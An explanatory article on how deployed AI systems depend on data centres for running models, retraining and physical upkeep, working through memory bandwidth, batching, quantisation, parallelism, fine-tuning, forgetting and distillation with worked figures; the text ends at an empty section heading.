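# Why deployed AI systems depend on data centres, and whether they will go on doing so

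## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on a data centre?

A data centre is a building of networked computers, with its own power and cooling equipment, that serves many remote users. Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people knowingly use runs in data centres. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes the usual arrangement, in which users send prompts to a model in a data centre and the provider pays for the machines, recovering the cost through subscriptions and contracts. Companies also train their large models centrally. PYMNTS's *Google Pushes AI Onto Devices* lists the drawbacks of this arrangement: requests take time to travel, the infrastructure costs money, and users' data has to move across networks.

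Some phones run small AI models themselves, and a driverless car steers with computers it carries. So we can only say whether a system depends on a data centre once we specify what the data centre does for it. The data centre may run the model or produce improved versions of it, and both jobs rely on people to keep the machines and their power supply working.

### One request, from a phone and back

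Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how long to boil an egg. The app on the phone encrypts the question and sends it over the internet to a data centre. Software there cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word, because a language model reads and writes one token at a time. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. OpenAI computed those numbers beforehand from an enormous amount of text, in a process called training.

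To produce an answer, the computers combine the tokens of the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 such rounds. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. The computers send each token to the phone as it is generated, which is why a chatbot's answer appears gradually.

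The phone did almost none of this work. It took in the question, sent it to the data centre and displayed the reply. It never held the model's weights, which for a large model would not fit in its memory. A data centre can also spread the cost of the machines over many users. A local model runs on the user's own phone, computer, vehicle or robot. It uses its weights to produce tokens in the same loop, but the question does not have to travel to a data centre.

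The exchange also left the weights unchanged, so the model has learned nothing about eggs or the person who asked. If that person asks a follow-up question, the model can take the first one into account only because software feeds the earlier text in again. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* describes this for an application that customers install on their own computers. Each time Claude, the company's model, responds, the application sends Anthropic a request with the whole conversation so far, including the contents of files that Claude has read, the output of commands and any images. Some chatbots also keep notes about a user and add them to later requests as more text for the model to read, which doesn't change the weights either.

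A very large number of people now use AI through this loop. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) still put it at more than 1.2 billion in December. The figure is OpenAI's own, and because it counts people, it is a poor measure of how much computing they use. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, from earlier in 2026, gives a better measure, reporting that the interfaces through which outside software calls the company's models were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day at that rate.

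### Three dependences and a test for each

Dependence on remote machines for running the model (inference) is the easiest kind to detect. Cutting the network connection shows within a few seconds whether the system can still answer without them.

The dependence on data centres for retraining takes longer to show. Using a model does not change its weights, so lasting changes to its knowledge or behaviour require someone to compute new weights, either from scratch or by adjusting the existing ones (fine-tuning). For large models, that work happens in data centres. If a model ran for some months without new weights, it would still work, but it would answer as it did on the first day. Its answers would not reflect last month's change in the tax rules or the new version of a programming library, and any trick found to make it misbehave would still work unless other software blocked it.

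Web search hides part of this ageing. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI's Adam Fry says that users have moved into subjects that need fresh information, such as finance and health, where ChatGPT searches the web to keep its answers current. A search adds a current web page to the text that the model reads, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to reason about the page, and the model loses access to the page once it drops out of that text.

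An AI system also depends on physical upkeep, because chips fail, fans wear out, and power stations need fuel and staff. In this test, the network stays up and the newest weights are in place, but all human labour stops. Even with a perfect power supply, the hardware would fail within years because nobody would repair it. The electricity could fail far sooner, and the computers would then stop at once.

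Each test removes one support and leaves the other two in place. In practice the supports can fail together, since the cable that carries a user's questions usually also delivers new weights. But a system can also be free of one dependence while remaining wholly subject to the others. People who call an AI system "self-contained" usually mean that it runs on hardware it carries with it. In a stronger sense, the word means that the system also learns on that hardware, though neither sense covers repairs.

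### Four systems under the tests

The table applies the tests to a chatbot, a coding agent whose software runs on a laptop but calls a remote model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) on a desktop computer, and a driverless car.

| System | Running: seconds after the connection fails | Retraining: months after the last new weights | Upkeep: years after the last human repair |
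|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a phone | Stops | Works, with ageing knowledge | Stops when the data centre gives out |
| Coding agent on a laptop, remote model | Model stops; software and files remain | Works, without knowledge of newer programming tools | Stops when the data centre or the laptop gives out |
| Open-weight model on a desktop | Works | Works as on the day of the download, unless the owner adjusts it | Stops when the desktop gives out |
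| Driverless car | Can drive; loses remote advice | Can drive, with ageing software | Stops, probably long before |

A coding agent is the case most likely to mislead, because so much of it is on the user's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a program that reads a user's files, edits them and runs commands, with a language model choosing each step. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. If the connection is lost in the middle of a task, the program will still open, and the user's files will still be on the disk, along with transcripts of recent sessions, which the software keeps for 30 days by default. But the agent can't continue the task, because it can't reach the model that chooses the next step.

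The same product also has a browser version, in which the program and the working copy of the code are on virtual machines that Anthropic manages. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its always-on personal agents, called dots. Mediasat reports that each one gets its own remote computer for tasks on the web. In these products the data centre supplies the computer the agent works on as well as the model. A coding agent can also be connected to an open-weight model running on the same laptop, in which case the first test gives a different result for what looks like the same program.

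Retraining happens centrally whichever version a person uses. Anthropic lets users on its consumer plans choose whether their sessions may be used to train future models, and keeps the data of those who agree for five years. By default, it does not train on commercial customers' code or prompts. When a user agrees, Anthropic collects the data and trains a later model on it. Nothing on the user's laptop learns from the sessions, so the user sees the result only when that model is released.

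With the open-weight model on a desktop, the weights are a file on the owner's disk, and inference needs no connection. The second test gives a less clear-cut answer here than for the chatbot, because the owner can adjust the weights to some extent, but a new generation of the model still has to come from a developer with far more computing power. The owner also takes over the upkeep. Mitchell points out that when businesses run inference locally, the cost shifts into hardware, memory, energy and management, and the company still has to buy and maintain machines.

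The driverless car does best on the first test. Fox News reported in August 2026 that the cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, handle the full driving task with on-board computing. Waymo says its newest design runs two computing systems in parallel so that one can take over if the other fails. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any given time to advise a fleet of 3,000 vehicles remotely. They respond when a car's software sends a question, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) adds that the car keeps acting on its own information while it waits for a reply. These are a company's statements about its own product, made when it was also writing to Congress on the subject, but a ratio of one person to about 43 cars fits an advisory role much better than a driving one.

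The advice does matter at times. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement quoted in a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the cars also sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and replies came late, and images from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. Although each car could drive without help, the fleet still got stuck. The human attention needed to answer the requests was scarce, so more computers in the cars would have helped only if they had made the requests unnecessary. A robotaxi also receives its bookings over the network, so if it permanently lost its connection, it could still drive but could not work as a taxi.

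No system in the table passes the third test. The car probably fails it soonest, because it needs charging, new tyres and clean sensors. How self-contained a system is therefore depends on the kind of support being considered. A car can be nearly independent of remote machines from one second to the next and still need human help every day.

### A data centre is not the same as a company

An AI system can depend on a data centre without depending on a particular company, such as OpenAI or Google, and vice versa.

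Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic itself or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm with accounts at two of them has some protection if one provider breaks down or ends its contract, but it still depends on data centres as much as before. Anthropic says that Claude Code requests made through Microsoft's service go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so a firm that buys from both companies may still depend on one set of machines. Anthropic's documentation also mentions a choice of hosting for Claude in Microsoft's service, so a customer has to check the particular deployment. Whichever company supplies the model, Claude Code sends the name of a website to an Anthropic server for a safety check before fetching a page from it. If a firm's network blocks that server, fetching fails until someone unblocks it or turns the check off.

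A bank or a hospital can run an open-weight model on servers in its own building. It then has its own data centre, though perhaps a very small one, and the model's developer cannot turn the model off. The institution still relies on outsiders for new weights and spare parts. Mitchell describes storage equipment makers, including Synology and QNAP, that are selling machines for this purpose, and warns that hardware companies have a commercial reason to talk up the shift.

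The reverse case is a model that runs on a phone and belongs entirely to the phone's maker. Apple builds such models into its operating system and passes harder tasks to its own cloud. The easier tasks don't need a data centre, but the user depends on Apple to provide new versions of the weights and to decide which requests leave the device. That decision can differ from one request to the next, and the user may not see it. The surest way to find out is to repeat the first test by switching the phone to flight mode and asking the same thing.

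## Why does running a large model take a data centre?

The main reason is memory. A machine running a language model has to hold all of the weights in fast memory and read many or all of them again for every token it generates. The largest models don't fit in a laptop's memory. Smaller ones run better on a laptop than most people expect, but the laptop reads the weights for only one person, while a data centre uses each reading to serve dozens or hundreds of users.

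### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the computer runs the user's prompt through the model. It already has every token of the prompt, so it can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next block. In the second phase, called decode, the computer writes the answer one token at a time. It can't start on a token until it has produced the one before, so it has to fetch the same weights again for every token.

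Decode would be even slower if the computer had to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. To avoid this, it keeps some intermediate results for every token so far, called keys and values, in memory. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with the text. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research centre imec, gives the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With those dimensions, the cache holds about 65,000 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes up 1.3 GB on top of the weights.

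During decode, a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so if weights are stored in two bytes, the chip does one operation for each byte it reads. By imec's figures, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it decodes for a single user, its arithmetic units therefore do less than 1% of the work they could. They stay busy during prefill because the chip uses each byte it reads for thousands of tokens.

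So for one user there is a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens a second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second. The speed limit calculated from it leaves out the KV cache and all overhead, so real systems run somewhat slower.

### The same model on a laptop and on a shared chip

A model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), takes up 15 GB. The chip has to read all of these weights to generate each token. A high-end laptop chip that reads 546 GB a second can do this about 36 times a second, so it generates at most 36 tokens a second, which is fast enough for conversation. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that a few years ago 10 tokens a second was considered human reading speed and good enough.

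Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, reads 4.8 TB a second, which limits it to 320 tokens a second for one user. That is nine times the speed of a laptop, a poor return on such an expensive chip if only one person uses it. Operators therefore batch many users' requests and process them together. With 64 users in a batch, the chip reads the 15 GB once and computes the next token for all 64. If reading speed is still the limit, each user gets 320 tokens a second and the chip writes about 20,000 in total, about 560 times as many as the laptop.

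The arithmetic units may not be fast enough for 20,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 60 billion operations, two for each parameter, so that rate needs about 1.2 × 10^15 operations a second. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the summary, gives the H100's speed as 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, and assumes that real workloads reach 70% of these speeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic units, so it could produce only about 11,700 tokens a second with 16-bit arithmetic but could just reach 20,000 with 8-bit.

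Erdil also gives a formula for the batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long: bytes per weight times operations per second, divided by twice the memory bandwidth. In this example, that is 52 users with 16-bit arithmetic. Until the batch reaches that size, adding a user takes almost no extra time, so the cost per token falls. Adding more users after that slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token further.

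The KV caches are a tighter limit. The weights leave 126 GB of the H200's 141 GB of memory, or just under 2 GB for each of the 64 users. Suppose the cache takes 0.25 MB per token, between the 0.13 MB of Llama 3 8B and the 0.36 MB that Erdil gives for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Each user then has room for about 7,900 tokens, enough for a long article but not for an afternoon with a coding agent. The chip also has to read every user's cache at every step, and batching can't share those reads among users, because each cache serves only one user. The table shows how this changes the limits, in tokens a second, counting only memory reads.

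| Text in each conversation | Laptop, one user | H200, each of 64 users | H200, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 36 | 320 | 20,500 |
| 1,000 tokens | 36 | 155 | 9,900 |
| 7,500 tokens | 32 | 36 | 2,300 |

In the bottom row, each of the 64 users sharing the chip gets hardly more speed than the laptop's owner. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, stores the keys and values in compressed form, which requires extra arithmetic. Erdil puts its cache at about 60 kilobytes per token. A cache of that size would raise the speeds in the bottom row to about 110 tokens a second for each user and 7,000 in total.

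Providers choose how many users to put on a chip with this trade-off in mind. According to imec, total output at first climbs steeply with each added user while the others lose little speed, but once cache reads dominate, each new user slows the rest and the total barely grows. The early gains can be large. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, modelled Llama 3 70B on 128 chips with 4,000 tokens of text per user. Letting each user's speed drop from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second raised output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

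### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop, but the largest open models are far too big. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the company's open-weight model at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 2.1 TB.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. The usual method divides the weights into small groups, saves one scaling factor for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few levels. There are 16 levels with 4 bits and only four with 2 bits. The rounding errors change the model's output slightly at 8 bits, and more with fewer bits. On a single chip, saving memory also makes the model faster. The laptop in the example writes 36 tokens a second, but would write only 9 if the weights were stored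 at 16 bits.

For a data centre, the saving is mainly in the number of chips. Erdil estimates that a provider would serve Llama 3 70B most efficiently on 13 H100s at 16 bits, at a cost of $0.70 per million tokens. At 4 bits, it would need only four chips and the cost would fall to $0.23, while each user's speed would rise from 83 to 122 tokens a second. These estimates do not account for the loss of quality.

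Even at 4 bits, Mistral Large 4 is far too big for a laptop. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the file is about 610 GB and that the model needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. Apple's MacBook Pro has at most 128 GB of memory, and its Mac Studio desktop at most 512 GB. Other developers have compressed the model to between 302 and 378 GB at 2 bits, and to 233 GB at 1 bit. Those versions fit in the desktop, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much the compression degrades the model.

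The laptop's bandwidth would be adequate if it had enough memory to hold the model. At 4 bits, each token requires reading about 26 GB of active parameters, so at 546 GB a second the laptop could generate up to 21 tokens a second.

### Why mixture of experts needs many users

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but reads only a small share of them for each token, because it is a mixture of experts. The designers split much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, there are 128 experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that all tokens share.

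The next token may go to four different experts, so every expert has to stay in fast memory. A lone user therefore occupies four data-centre chips while using about 5% of the weights they hold at each step. Serving more users at once would use more of the experts, but the amount of reading per user falls slowly. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a second user needs the same weights that the chip has just read for the first. In a mixture of experts, the second user's token will probably go to other experts, and the chip has to read their weights too.

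Erdil gives the expected share of experts that a batch of b users needs as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For Mistral Large 4, s is 32, not counting the shared expert. The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly and independently across the experts, which is only roughly true in practice.

| Users in the batch | Experts read, of 128 | Experts read per user |
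|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 29 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 111 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.5 |

Batching eight users cuts the reading per user by only a tenth, compared with seven-eighths in a dense model. The savings become large once the batch is big enough to use nearly all the experts, because additional users then share the same reading. Each token still needs little arithmetic, since it passes through only the active parameters. Erdil's most efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture of experts, batches 247 users on 54 H100s. For the dense Llama 3 70B, it batches 136 users on seven.

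### Many chips working as one

When a model doesn't fit on one chip, engineers can split it across several in either of two ways. In pipeline parallelism, the first chip holds the first layers of the network, the second chip the next layers, and so on, and each token passes down the line. The chips can work on different users' tokens simultaneously, but any one user's token is on only one chip at a time, so that user gains no speed. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer. Eight chips then read their slices at once, which makes the reading eight times as fast. But each chip has only part of the result, so the chips have to exchange and add up their parts before the calculation can continue.

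These exchanges are why the chips need to be close together. Erdil counts four per layer, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large dense model, has 126 layers, so every token takes about 500 exchanges. Nvidia's communication software needs at least 6.8 microseconds for each, or 3.4 milliseconds per token. If the slices were on home computers with 20 milliseconds of delay between them, the same exchanges would take ten seconds per token. Distance slows a pipeline less, because it sends one message per handover. Five home computers in a chain could generate perhaps ten tokens a second for one user, if reading the weights took no time.

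Erdil's full model adds the communication time to the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time. It then searches for the batch size and number of chips that reach each speed most cheaply. Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour, that chips achieve 75% of their stated bandwidth, and that they can do nothing else while communicating.

A simplified version of the model shows why providers can't keep making a language model faster by buying more chips. Doubling the number of chips halves the reading time, but it also lengthens every exchange, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of chips. Eventually the exchanges add more time than the extra chips save, and the language model slows down. Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. GPT-4, going by an outside report of its design, reaches a top speed of only 56 tokens a second, on 173 chips.

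At this fastest setting, speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%. On a single laptop chip, which has no exchanges with other chips, doubling the bandwidth would double the speed. Speed also falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a dense model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this rule closely. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Erdil warns against reading too much into the match, since the simplified version leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out.

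Speculative decoding is one good way round the bandwidth limit. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates that this can double the speed of a large model at the same cost.

In the Nvidia study, Davies and colleagues estimate how fast hardware could go with perfectly timed memory reads, no software overhead, and exchanges among more than 16 chips that take just 1.5 microseconds. Under these assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B reaches 86 tokens a second for one user on eight chips and 776 on 128 chips, so sixteen times the hardware gives nine times the speed. Erdil's model reaches at most 122 tokens a second for the same network, on 48 H100s with speculative decoding. The Nvidia study assumes somewhat faster chips, but much of the gap comes from the assumed exchange times. The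 Nvidia figures are best read as targets for engineers, and Erdil's as closer to what a provider could buy in 2025.

The study's result on capacity is more directly useful because it doesn't depend on ideal timing. Serving Llama 3.1 405B to 32 users with 64,000 tokens of text each takes at least 881 GB of memory, of which 504 GB is KV cache. The study also concludes that conventional memory chips beat more exotic designs on cost, provided the exchanges are fast. That conclusion favours the researchers' employer, which sells conventional chips.

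A large model can run on equipment that fits in one server cabinet, which a hospital or a university could house. All the examples in Mistral Large 4's documentation, for instance, run on eight chips, according to news.at, and eight chips fit in one cabinet. Companies with hundreds of millions of users need enormous sites because they run a great many copies of their models and also train models there.

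### Idle hours

Batching lets a chip do more in each second it works, and sharing the chip among many users keeps it working for more of the day. Suppose someone has a model write 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words. The laptop in the example would finish in about nine minutes and leave its model idle for more than 99% of the day. The H200, at the 9,900 tokens a second in the middle row of the first table, could serve about 43,000 such people if their requests arrived evenly around the clock.

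People ask more questions in the afternoon than at four in the morning, and a provider has to buy enough chips for the busiest hour. A provider with customers on several continents can even out the peaks somewhat, and it can save work that isn't urgent for the quiet hours. Reading prompts also takes up chip time. Even if idle time and prompt reading cut the chip's output to a quarter, it would still serve more than 10,000 people.

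The laptop's idle time is less wasteful than it looks, because its owner also bought it for other purposes. A fair comparison sets the provider's charge against the additional cost of running the model locally, which is mostly electricity and any extra memory the owner had to buy. That cost may be small for someone who already owns a suitable machine, but for someone who would have to buy one just to run a model, it includes the machine's full price, idle hours and all.

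### When sharing stops paying

Erdil notes that even a simple signal to a server and back often takes around 100 milliseconds. On a short prompt, the laptop runs the 30-billion-parameter model at 36 tokens a second, and the shared chip in the data centre runs it at 155. A 200-token answer therefore takes 5.6 seconds on the laptop and 1.4 seconds from the data centre, including the signal delay. The laptop finishes first only when the answer is shorter than about five tokens.

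That still covers some useful work, such as suggesting the next word or deciding which app should handle a spoken command. These tasks can often use a much smaller model, which widens the laptop's advantage. Running a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the laptop can generate at most 364 tokens a second. At that speed it finishes before the larger remote model whatever the length of the answer, though its answers will be worse. Network delay also rules out the data centre when a machine has to react within a few hundredths of a second.

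Long prompts favour the data centre again, because prefill depends on arithmetic speed. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with this model takes about 6 × 10^14 operations. The H200 needs 1.2 seconds for this at half its 16-bit capacity, which Erdil regards as a realistic minimum for prefill. A laptop chip with a thirtieth of the arithmetic speed would need 36 seconds, so a network delay of a tenth of a second hardly affects the comparison.

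Low demand removes the other advantage. If only one person uses the H200, it generates at most 320 tokens a second and does about 2% of the arithmetic it could. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, a million tokens would cost about $1.74, compared with less than six cents when 64 users share the chip with 1,000 tokens of text each. If that one person uses it for only an hour a day, the cost rises to about $42. A small organisation that installs its own server for privacy may face similar costs. A mixture of experts makes the problem worse, because the organisation has to pay for memory that holds mostly unused weights.

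Even a busy provider can have too little demand for one set of weights to batch efficiently. Batching works because all the users in a batch share the same weights. If a provider retrained the whole model separately for each customer, the chip would have to hold and read a separate copy for each, and the 64 users in the example would need 960 GB for weights instead of 15 GB. Providers avoid most of this by leaving the main model unchanged and giving each customer a small set of additional weights. A model that rewrote all its weights as it learned from each user would lose most of the savings from batching.

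## Why can a deployed model not retrain itself?

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, and using the model doesn't change them. The owner of an open-weight model can make small changes to it overnight on a good desktop computer. But turning last year's model into this year's takes thousands of times more arithmetic than a desktop can do in a year, and it requires data and tests that an individual user doesn't have.

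### What an update involves

Training uses existing text, so the token that follows each point in a passage is already known. The computer runs a passage through the model, compares the model's scores for each next token with the token that follows, and measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error. This list of corrections is called the gradient. A program called an optimiser uses it to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the computer repeats the process with the next batch of text.

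A chatbot in use only runs text through the model, without updating it. It also has no correct answer to compare its output with. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't supply the correct time, and rarely reports back on whether the chatbot's answer worked. A correction or a thumbs-up is some evidence, but users are sometimes wrong, and a few would deliberately teach a model falsehoods.

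A developer begins an update by gathering better training data, such as recent web pages, licensed text, problems with checkable answers, and conversations from users who have agreed to share them. The developer then trains further from the existing weights or starts again from random ones. Shorter rounds of training then teach the model to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. Testers compare the result with the previous version, since a model that has improved at programming may have got worse at Polish or become easier to trick. Finally, the developer copies the new weights to its data centres or offers them for download.

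### The arithmetic for 30 billion parameters

The 30-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. Training needs more precise numbers because the optimiser's steps are often much smaller than the gap between two 4-bit levels, so rounding would erase them. The standard training method also keeps several numbers in memory for each weight.

| Kept for each weight | Bytes |
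|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes a parameter, training the model takes 480 GB, 32 times the memory it needs to run. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the more precise copy and puts the minimum at 12 bytes, which would still be 360 GB. Neither figure includes the intermediate results from each layer, which the computer has to store or recalculate for the backward pass.

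The amount of arithmetic is a much bigger obstacle than memory. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards takes about four more. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (3 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

Yuan and colleagues measured about 30 trillion operations a second when they trained a smaller model on an RTX 3090, an Nvidia graphics card for gaming computers. At that speed, the calculation would take about 2,850 years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, would finish it in eight days.

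A training run now under way is almost exactly this size. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data, which works out at 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Open Athena announced the run on 2 September and expects the main training to finish on 1 December. Finishing in three months would take about 800 H100s running continuously at the same 40%. Because every expert has weights to update, memory must hold all 535 billion parameters, which takes 8.6 TB at 16 bytes per parameter.

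### What a desktop computer can change

Training needs much less memory if the owner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model has a grid of 6,000 by 6,000 weights, or 36 million. LoRA adds two smaller grids, 6,000 by 16 and 16 by 6,000, whose product is a correction the same shape as the original. Together the two grids contain 192,000 numbers, about 0.5% as many as the full grid.

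That makes about 160 million trainable weights across the whole model. At 16 bytes each, they take 2.6 GB on top of the 15 GB for the frozen weights, so the job fits on a 24 GB graphics card if the training passages are short. The computer still has to run each token forwards and backwards through the entire model, but it skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so each token takes about four operations per parameter. An RTX 3090 would need about 11 hours to train on 10 million tokens, or perhaps 75 long novels.

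In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. They fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card in under 12 hours, and a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB professional card in 24 hours.

This kind of training works well for a house style, a fixed output format or a narrow task with plenty of examples, but it can't replace a new generation of the model. Ten million tokens is less than a millionth of the text in the full training run, and most of the difference between one generation and the next comes from the rest of that run.

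### Why new training damages old abilities

Even with enough computing power, the owner would run into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. Each weight contributes to many abilities, but the gradient reflects only the text in the current batch. If someone trains a model only on tax documents for a week, the optimiser will make whatever changes improve the model's predictions about tax. Some of those changes will make the model worse at chemistry, and the damage will not show up in training because the data contains no chemistry.

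In the original training run, developers avoid this forgetting by shuffling all the subjects together. In later rounds they mix some of the old data back in, which is called replay. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using replay twice on a model of 72 billion parameters. Natural web text of the kind used earlier made up about 25% of a final phase on higher-quality data, and 20% of the last stage of training for conversation. An owner at home could copy the method but would usually lack the old data, because few developers of open-weight models publish it. The owner would also need tests broad enough to catch losses in subjects that nobody thought to check.

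Research on continual learning aims to make models that can learn repeatedly without this damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a model with just over a billion parameters a large table of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that the new text used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. The model's score on general-knowledge questions it had handled before fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% with the new method, which taught it the new facts about equally well. The result is impressive for isolated facts in a small model, but a skill such as programming in a new language probably involves many more weights, and it is less clear that a few slots could hold it.

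*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of training material instead. A 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, wrote notes on its implications, and then trained on the notes. The researchers rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. When questioned without the passage, the model got 33.5% right after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on its notes as well. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%. But as the researchers applied more updates, the model's answers about earlier passages got worse. Testing one set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds. Brains keep learning for decades without comparable forgetting, which is one reason some engineers want to build hardware that works more like a brain.

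### Pooled data and a single version to test

Even if forgetting were solved, developers would still have reasons to retrain centrally. One person who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with a model produces 7.3 million a year, and would take two million years to produce 15 trillion. A service with ten million such users collects that many in 75 days. Most chat makes poor training material, so this comparison exaggerates the service's advantage, but a large service also sees rare problems. If a mistake occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a user who encounters it will probably think it was bad luck, while the provider sees it every day and can write examples that correct it. Makers of driverless cars pool data from their fleets for the same reason.

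Central updates are also easier to test. If a million devices each retrained their own copy of the model, a test of one copy would reveal little about the others, and the developer couldn't reproduce a reported fault without the weights from that device. With one set of weights, the developer can test the model before release and go back to the previous version if something goes wrong. But any fault the tests miss reaches every user at once.

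### Search, notes and long prompts

Because the weights are frozen, providers use web search and stored notes to change what the model reads. A model that accepts very long prompts can also read a whole manual or a company's style guide before it answers. For facts and preferences, this is often better than retraining, because a user can read, correct or delete a note, or keep it when a new model arrives. Nobody knows how to remove a single fact from a model's weights as cleanly as one can delete a note.

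The model has to process the notes in every conversation, though, and that takes memory and time. With a KV cache of 0.25 MB per token, 100,000 tokens of notes take up 25 GB, more than the weights of the 30-billion-parameter model. Processing them takes about 12 seconds on an H200 and six minutes on a laptop. Software can save the cache on a disk and load it the next day, but the cache still takes up memory while the model uses it.

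Notes also do little to improve a model's skills. A model that was not trained on a particular language can look up the rules in a grammar and write passable sentences. Writing a thousand sentences does not make it more fluent, except where someone has saved a useful note, and without the grammar it loses the ability. Retraining changes how the model handles everything it reads, including subjects that nobody thought to write notes about.

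### Small models made from large ones

A model on a phone or laptop may run without a data centre, but its developer almost certainly trained it in one. A larger model, also trained in a data centre, usually supplied some of the training material. In this process, called distillation, the small model learns to reproduce the larger one's output. It can copy the finished text or the scores that the larger model gives each possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone.

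*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much smaller models can gain from training on a larger model's output. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters and works through problems step by step, to help produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

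Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight models, all trained with distillation. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to run on many phones, on 4 trillion tokens. That training took about 10^23 operations, not counting the teacher model's work, and would take about a century on the RTX 3090. An enthusiast can distil at home by asking a large remote model for examples and fine-tuning a small local model on them, but the examples still come from a data centre.

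### Training on machines that are far apart

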